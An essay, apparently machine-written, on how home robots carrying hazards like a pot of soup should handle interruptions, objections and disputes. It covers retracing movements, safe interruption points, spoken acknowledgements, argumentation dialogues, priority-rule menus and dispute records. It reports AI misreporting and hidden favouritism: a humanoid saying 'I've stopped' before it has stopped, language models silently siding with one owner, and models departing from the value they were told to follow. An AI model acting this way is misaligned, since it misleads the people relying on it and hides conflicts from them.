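A robot told to switch tasks, rather than to postpone its current one, may carry on with the old task. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) tests for this weakness by changing instructions early, midway and late in the task. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different team from CIRRA's, have the robot first retrace its movements to a position from which its policy can begin the new task, which they call "undo before redo". The VITA-E humanoid also goes back first when it switches tasks.

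The software keeps a list of the commands the robot has carried out. To undo them, it runs through the list backwards and reverses each movement, so "forward 10 centimetres, then left 5" becomes "right 5 centimetres, then back 10". The gripper stays open throughout. The policy then receives the new instruction, and the whole procedure requires no retraining.

In simulation, a trained policy received the corrected task after three action chunks, or 30 commands. It completed that task in 7% of runs when it continued from where it was and in 91% when it retraced its movements first. Retracing raised a second policy's success rate from 20% to 100%. When the correction changed only the object, as in "the milk, not the butter", the two policies succeeded in 71% and 47% of runs without retracing and in every run with it.

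Success also depended on when the robot retraced. In another test, the robot had misheard the task, and a separate AI model watched it and corrected the instruction. The two policies succeeded in 96% and 100% of runs when the robot retraced at the first correction, but in 56% and 76% when it waited until the watching model reported that the robot was doing the wrong task.

Retracing after every change of wording undid correct movements, which cut success from 81% to 59% in a test with unusually phrased requests and a constant error added to the arm's commands. The soup robot should therefore not go back to the stove when somebody says "slower" or "the table by the window".

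Some of RoboThink's rules would be dangerous for a robot carrying a pot of soup. If it opened its grippers before retracing its path, it would drop the pot, so it would have to hold on until the pot was back on the stove. Retracing three metres at 0.25 m/s takes 12 seconds, and the software replays the commands without consulting the policy, so it would not detect a child who had moved in behind the robot. The watching model took about eight seconds for each check, during which the simulated robot stood still. A robot that kept walking with the soup would cover two metres during each check.

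Retracing also reverses only the robot's movements. If the robot has ladled soup into a bowl for a guest who didn't want any, running its commands backwards returns the ladle to the pot but leaves the soup in the bowl. Grid Robotics says that many physical actions can't be undone like this, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of software. A careful designer would mark the irreversible steps and have the robot pause briefly before each one, since that is the last moment when an objection can fully succeed.

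Sometimes the robot can repair the situation instead. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot that has dropped an object finds it, grasps it again and checks the width of its gripper to confirm that it is holding something. It carries the object close to the destination, checks again and then lets the VLA resume the original instruction. This would not work if the drop did harm that picking the object up can't undo, such as spilling a pot of soup.

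### How long an objection has to wait

CIRRA's labels are its weak point. A designer labels "not that way" in advance as taking effect either at once or only after the current step, and the dinner guest who says it doesn't know that the label exists.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the tasks of CIRRA's humanoid by when they could be interrupted. Putting a block in a basket was "immediate" because halting does no harm. Swapping items between two plates had a safe stopping point after each item, and putting a block in a drawer had one after each stage. Putting a ball into a hand-held can was "uninterruptible" because letting go would drop the ball or the can. They always labelled walking "immediate", reasoning that the robot can stop at any time.

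That is reasonable for a robot with empty hands, but one carrying a full pot has to stop gently. The label should therefore depend on what the robot is holding as well as on the skill. The criteria also consider only whether halting would endanger an object, but a robot whose elbow is about to hit a child should stop even if it drops a can.

The spacing of safe points determines how long people have to wait. If they are evenly spaced and an objection can come at any moment,

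average wait = time between safe points ÷ 2

The longest delay before an objection takes effect is the time between two safe points. Suppose the robot ladles soup into six bowls, taking ten seconds for each. If the designer labels the whole job "uninterruptible", the delay is 30 seconds on average and up to a minute. With a safe point after each bowl, it is five seconds on average and ten at most. Giving the same label to the 16-second walk would make "not that way" almost useless, because the robot could pass the child before the objection took effect.

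Designers may also label a step "uninterruptible" because they have not worked out how to end it early. A robot that is pouring can tip the pot upright again. A robot with a ball in one hand and a can in the other can usually hold still, even if it can't leave to do something else. A single label can't distinguish pausing from switching to another job, so a better design would state separately how soon the robot can do each.

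The manufacturer is in the best position to supply these times because it can interrupt a skill at hundreds of moments and record what falls, tips or spills. Grid Robotics proposes that every skill come with a description of how it behaves when someone cancels it and what state it leaves for the next skill. The owner knows other things, such as whether a toddler lives in the house, and should be able to ask for more frequent safe points. But an owner in a hurry shouldn't be able to remove the safe points that protect other people. Guests have no say in this, which is a good reason for manufacturers to test the labels with people near the robot as well as with objects in its hands.

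An emergency has to override the label, but CIRRA does not make clear how. Its written test counts urgent orders as interruptions, yet in the humanoid trials the robot still waited for the moment set by the label when an order began "Now go". Those orders were for ordinary chores, so the trials did not show what the robot would do if somebody was about to get hurt.

Other designs handle emergencies outside the planner. In Khalastchi's system, commands such as "stop" could bypass the stage that planned social behaviour. Grid Robotics proposes a fast monitor, separate from the main AI model, that tracks the user, the robot and the surroundings. It could slow or stop the robot under fixed rules without waiting for the planner. In either design, labelling a task "uninterruptible" could delay the robot's next job but could not delay an emergency stop. The soup robot would stop advancing at once,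 keep the pot level and then look for somewhere to put it down.

### Telling people when the robot will comply

For a few seconds, a robot that is waiting for a safe point looks just like one that is ignoring the person. The person may repeat the order, push the arm or press the emergency button, any of which could spill the soup. The robot therefore needs to acknowledge the instruction before it complies.

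A robot could signal each of the three stages of a cancellation. The soup robot could play a short tone as soon as it hears an instruction, because a spoken reply can take more than two seconds to begin. Once it has understood, it could say "I'll go to the counter when the pot is level, in about two seconds", and when it turns, "going to the counter now".

When a person told HODAgent's humanoid to stop approaching, it replied "I've stopped my task" before it could confirm that it had. The part of the software that heard the request wrote this reply in the same output that passed the request to the planner. A robot should say "stopping" until its sensors show that it is standing still.

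The order in which a robot speaks and moves affects how people interpret it. When somebody turned down Alice's invitation to play a game, the robot turned away, paused and only then said "No worries, it's all good", because the language model took longer to produce the sentence than the robot took to turn. This made the robot seem to be sulking. A soup robot that swung the pot away from a guest before speaking could also seem offended, and might startle the guest.

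None of these experiments measured how people react when a robot tells them to wait. The BRIDGE robot's confirmations reassured older people, but the robot acted on their requests within about two seconds. People may be less patient with a robot that says it will comply in 40 seconds.

If the robot says how long it will take to respond, people at least have a chance to reject the wait. A guest who hears "I'll move after I've filled the bowls, in about 40 seconds" can answer "no, now", and the robot can stop after the current ladleful.

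## Disputing a robot's decision with reasons

A guest who says "no, now" may get the robot to move sooner without learning why it planned to wait. Pushes, joysticks and most spoken corrections likewise change what the robot does without either side giving a reason.

Contesting a decision means asking for the reasons behind it and, if they are poor, asking for it to be reversed. Suppose the soup robot is about to put the pot down on the guest's left. If the guest shoves its arm so that the pot lands somewhere else, the guest has corrected the robot. To contest the decision, the guest could ask "why there?", hear "it's the nearest clear spot" and answer "it isn't clear, my arm's in a sling and I can't move it". The robot then has to defend its choice or give it up. If the guest had only shoved its arm, the robot might still treat the left side as clear when it brings the next pot.

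Anyone affected by a robot's decision should be able to contest it, even if they lack the strength, controls or authority to correct the robot. The guest has no authority over the robot but has a good claim to an answer, because the soup could spill on them.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". It treats contestability as backward-looking, like an appeal against a refused loan. In the kitchen, the robot may have chosen the spot while still at the stove, but the guest can dispute the choice while the pot is in the air, in time to prevent the harm by revoking it.

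### A menu of priority rules

Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about whose needs should come first. Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, considers robots that use a large language model and can help only one person at a time. Such a robot could serve the most urgent case, the person at the front of the queue or the most vulnerable person. A manufacturer that builds in one of these rules without telling anyone has taken a side on whose needs come first. But if every user can change the rule, people have to settle a question of fairness in a hurry, and some will pressure others.

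Ng's alternative splits the decision between three groups. The institution that runs the robot approves a short menu of rules and excludes discriminatory ones. Authorised staff choose one rule from this menu for a period, such as a shift, with limits on how often they can switch. The people who use the robot cannot change the rule, but they can challenge how it has affected them.

In Ng's example, a guide robot works in a busy passage between a railway station and a shopping centre, and staff have chosen "urgency first" as its rule. A tourist asks for directions at almost the same time as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot attends to the lost wallet and tells the tourist, "Priority mode: urgent needs first — I'll return to you next". The tourist can object by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. The robot then gives a brief explanation and offers to call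 staff, but it refuses if the tourist tries to change the rule.

A challenge can succeed without changing the rule. Suppose the tourist's train leaves in four minutes. The tourist can accept the rule that urgent needs come first but argue that catching the train is more urgent than reporting a wallet that is already lost.

The arrangement fits a home less well. The manufacturer could write the menu and the owner could choose from it, but only the owner could act as staff for a guest, and the owner may be the person the guest disagrees with.

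Ng has not tested the design with users. Ng proposes testing whether people can tell which rule is in force, predict when they will have to wait, and complete a challenge under time pressure, and whether they find the procedure fair regardless of who gets help first. One experiment would compare written scenes in which the robot's rule is unstated, stated, or stated with a way to challenge the result. In another, researchers would secretly control a robot that serves several people, to see how well the design works when there are interruptions. Ng also wants to find out who gives up on challenges and whether challenges ever lead institutions to revise their rules.

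The evaluation should also check that the robot follows the rule it announces. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten AI models on thousands of computer-generated household scenes, each with a choice of actions, about seven on average, that put different values first. When the instructions named a value that conflicted with a model's usual preferences, the model chose a wrong action about 80% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong about 85% of the time if only one action was right. A station robot built on such a model could announce "urgent needs first" but act on some other preference, and the tourist would then be challenging a rule that had played no part in the decision.

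### How a person and a robot can argue

In 2013, Sklar, Azhar and colleagues, in *A Case for Argumentation to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed a way for people and robots to exchange reasons. It uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents claims together with the evidence for and against them. An argument is a pair (*S*, *p*), in which *p* is the conclusion and *S* is its support. The support must be consistent, must lead to *p* and must contain nothing unnecessary. The soup robot's argument might be

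*S* = the left side is clear; the left side is nearest; a pot should go in the nearest clear spot

*p* = the pot should go on the left

The guest can undermine the robot's argument by denying part of its support ("It isn't clear, my arm's there") or rebut it by supporting the opposite conclusion ("The child can reach it there, and hot pots should be out of children's reach"). *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) draws a similar distinction for loans, where an applicant may really have a high salary but also debts large enough to outweigh it.

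Black and Sklar (2016), in *Computational argumentation to support multi-party human-robot interaction*, explain that it is reasonable to accept an argument under attack only if other accepted arguments attack each of its attackers. If the child has left the room, the robot can point this out, and its argument for the left side becomes acceptable again.

The exchange follows fixed rules. One side asserts a claim, and the other can accept it, assert the opposite or challenge it. If challenged, the first side must give its support for the claim. The robot keeps track of its own beliefs, its beliefs about what the person believes, and a list of what each side has claimed, called a commitment store. It may assert only what this information supports.

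The rules include no separate move for retracting a claim, but nobody can be committed to both a claim and its opposite, so a robot that accepts "it isn't clear" gives up "it's clear". Nobody may repeat a move, so every dialogue must end, either in agreement or in an impasse. It can still take too long for someone holding a pot of soup, because the rules set no time limit.

### What happened in the treasure hunt

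Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, tested these dialogues with 60 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each participant played a treasure hunt with two robots, which had limited energy and searched rooms the participant could not see. Twenty-seven participants worked with physical robots and 33 with simulated ones. A robot called Mary obeyed orders, while another, called Fiona, compared the participant's plan with its own and discussed any difference before acting.

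In one game, the participant wanted to search rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5 in that order, while Fiona proposed 4, 5, 6 and 3. The participant could click to agree, disagree or ask why. Fiona explained that its route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed. If the participant had still disagreed, Fiona would have followed the participant's plan.

Teams with Fiona spent longer deciding but then finished faster, travelled less and scored higher. Participants also found Fiona easier to collaborate with, trusted it more and felt they understood the task better. They did not report noticeably more mental effort, which surprised the researchers.

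It is less clear that the arguing produced the better scores. Fiona calculated an efficient route through the rooms, whereas participants working with Mary planned the order from a map without distance estimates. A robot that displayed the best route without arguing for it might have achieved much of the same gain. Fiona and the participant also shared a goal and agreed on the route before the robot set off. Neither is true of a guest who objects to a pot that is already on its way.

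### The case for argumentation in contestable AI

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that contestable systems in general need argumentation methods. In their view, a system must be able to explain its decision, interact with the person affected, and correct any fault that a successful objection reveals. The person must also have grounds for objecting. Many existing explanation methods give one answer and allow no follow-up questions. Argumentation could meet all of these needs, because the same network of claims and attacks can produce the explanation, incorporate the objection and identify what has to change.

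How much explanation a person needs depends on what they are contesting. A guest can reject the spot ("not there") without an explanation. To contest how the robot chose it, the guest has to know that the robot counted the left side as clear. Someone who objects to the system as a whole, perhaps because it always treats the space beside a seated person as free, needs to know how it generally behaves.

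This is a position paper, and Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that building complete systems will take considerable engineering. They also say an explanation should reflect the system's actual reasoning. That is hard to achieve with a VLA. Fiona could assert only what its stored beliefs supported, but a language model attached to a VLA can generate a plausible but false reason for a movement. The guest might then refute that reason, and the robot might still put the pot beside the sling. Disputes about where to put the pot would be more useful if ordinary software chose the spot from stated facts and rules.

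### Arguing while the pot is moving

Two rounds of question, answer and objection, at about ten seconds each, would take longer than the robot's 16-second walk. Sklar and colleagues partly allow for slow discussions by having the robot check its surroundings again before it acts. The second check would detect a child who had wandered into the route during the conversation, but the approach works only if the robot can wait.

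Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, concedes that high-stakes settings such as healthcare and warfare do not always allow people to contest a decision immediately. Kitchens allow more opportunity, since a robot carrying a pot of soup can usually put it on the counter and then discuss the decision. If someone asks "why there?" while the robot is still carrying the pot, it should slow down and give a reason in a few words.

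### When several people disagree

Fiona's rule that the person wins an unresolved dispute does not work when two people disagree. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, covers the case where someone else tries to command the robot during a task. It uses a language model to predict which response the robot's user would prefer, based on five of that user's earlier choices. In the kitchen, this would settle the guest's objection according to the owner's preferences.

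A robot may also have two owners with equal authority who disagree. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed five small and mid-sized language models to follow two opposing personas, with no rule about which took priority. The models recognised the conflict when asked about it directly, but often did not mention it while doing the task. They frequently favoured one side, and even apparent compromises could favour that side. If one owner says "table" and the other says "counter", a robot that behaved like this might go to the table without mentioning the disagreement.

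A designer could let anyone stop the robot, let people keep the pot away from their own bodies because it could burn them, and let the owners choose the room. A refusal would cover only the part that concerns the person refusing, as when a customer's friend turns down a toy in PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench. If two owners disagreed, the robot would say so and leave the pot on the stove or the counter until they agreed.

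Giving reasons in front of other people can also cause harm. Black and Sklar imagine an elderly woman, Ellie, who has lost her pills and tells her carer which rooms she has searched. Her robotic wheelchair reminds her that she also watched television in the living room. The reminder helps to find the pills, but Ellie disputes it, perhaps because she did not want the carer to know. To handle such cases, a robot would need a model of what each person believes about the others, which is difficult even with two people. If the soup robot avoids the guest's side because the owner mentioned that the guest's hands shake, it should not announce that reason to the table. It could say "I've been asked to leave space there" and let the owner explain.

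### People who cannot or do not object

Ng acknowledges that some people will find it harder than others to challenge the robot. A spoken phrase is little use to a guest who cannot speak or doesn't know the robot's language, and someone in a chair cannot reach a button on its back. A small child may be the person most at risk but cannot argue at all. People also stay quiet out of politeness, especially in somebody else's home. The robot should therefore accept a raised hand or a plain "no" as an objection and ask for the reason afterwards. It should never treat silence as agreement that the child is safe.

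### The person who takes the blame

Involving people in a decision can also make them responsible for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American coverage focused on the pilots. One pilot was pushing the controls forward while another pulled back, and the design gave neither any feedback about what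 the other was doing.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. But attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that this delay helped protect the technicians from blame, as did their having no way to see the malfunction.

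A home robot that invites objections could easily create a moral crumple zone. Azhar and Sklar let the person win disagreements partly because the law holds people responsible for what robots do. But suppose the robot warns that the left side is risky and gives the owner two seconds to answer. The owner says "just put it down", and the soup spills. The manufacturer could point to the owner's decision, although the robot had offered no safer option and so little time to answer, or could equally blame a guest for not objecting.

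### A quick remedy and a later review

A robot can decide what to do now and leave the question of who was right for later. If a guest objects, the robot makes a provisional choice, such as putting a pot on the counter, and saves a record of the dispute. The guest is safe within seconds, and someone can use the record to review the decision properly.

The provisional choice should be the safest one the robot can easily reverse, which may not be what the objector asked for. If the guest says "put it over there" and the way there passes the child, the robot should do something else. To prevent one person from delaying the soup indefinitely, a designer could borrow the rule against repetition and require a new reason for each further diversion, though not for requests to stop.

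Ng's robot would log the rule in force, the decision to make someone wait, the challenge, and the outcome of the challenge. A dispute over hot soup requires more detail than this.

| What the record must contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule in force and who chose it | Nearest clear spot, chosen by the owner |
| What the robot sensed and which options it considered | Left side judged clear; right side and counter also available |
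| The reason it gave at the time | "It's the nearest clear spot" |
| Who objected, when, and in what words | The guest, 2 seconds after the announcement: "My arm's there" |
| What the robot did and when its motion changed | Slowed after 0.6 seconds, then went to the counter |
| What each person could see and do, and for how long | The guest could speak but had no stop button, and had 4 seconds |
| The software version and the result of any review | Version in use that evening; review pending |

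The log's record of what people could see and do is the best protection against unfair blame. A log that contained only "owner approved" would be accurate but misleading. The robot also has to save the sensor data unaltered, because an explanation written the next morning might leave out the mistake.

Such a record contains the voices and movements of people at a private dinner. The robot could keep the most recent minute in temporary memory and save it only after an objection, a sudden stop or a spill. Guests should be able to get a copy of the part that concerns them, and the manufacturer should not be able to edit the record.

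In a later review, people can work through objections that they would have no time for while a pot is moving. Aijaz lists five grounds for contesting a machine's moral decisions. In this case, somebody could argue that the robot put convenience ahead of a person's safety, that it had the facts wrong, that it could not explain its decision, that its choice did not work in practice, or that people could not override it.

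*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends telling people their rights in plain language and giving them a simple way to file a challenge. A guest has no account with the manufacturer, so the robot could give the guest a short code that identifies the record. It is harder to say who should conduct the review. The reviewer should be impartial, which rules out both the owner, who chose the rule, and the manufacturer, whose product is in question. An ombudsman for consumer robots might handle reviews, at least for injuries and repeated complaints. If the reviewer found that the robot's test for a "clear" spot missed arms resting on the table, the manufacturer could correct the test in every robot that uses it.
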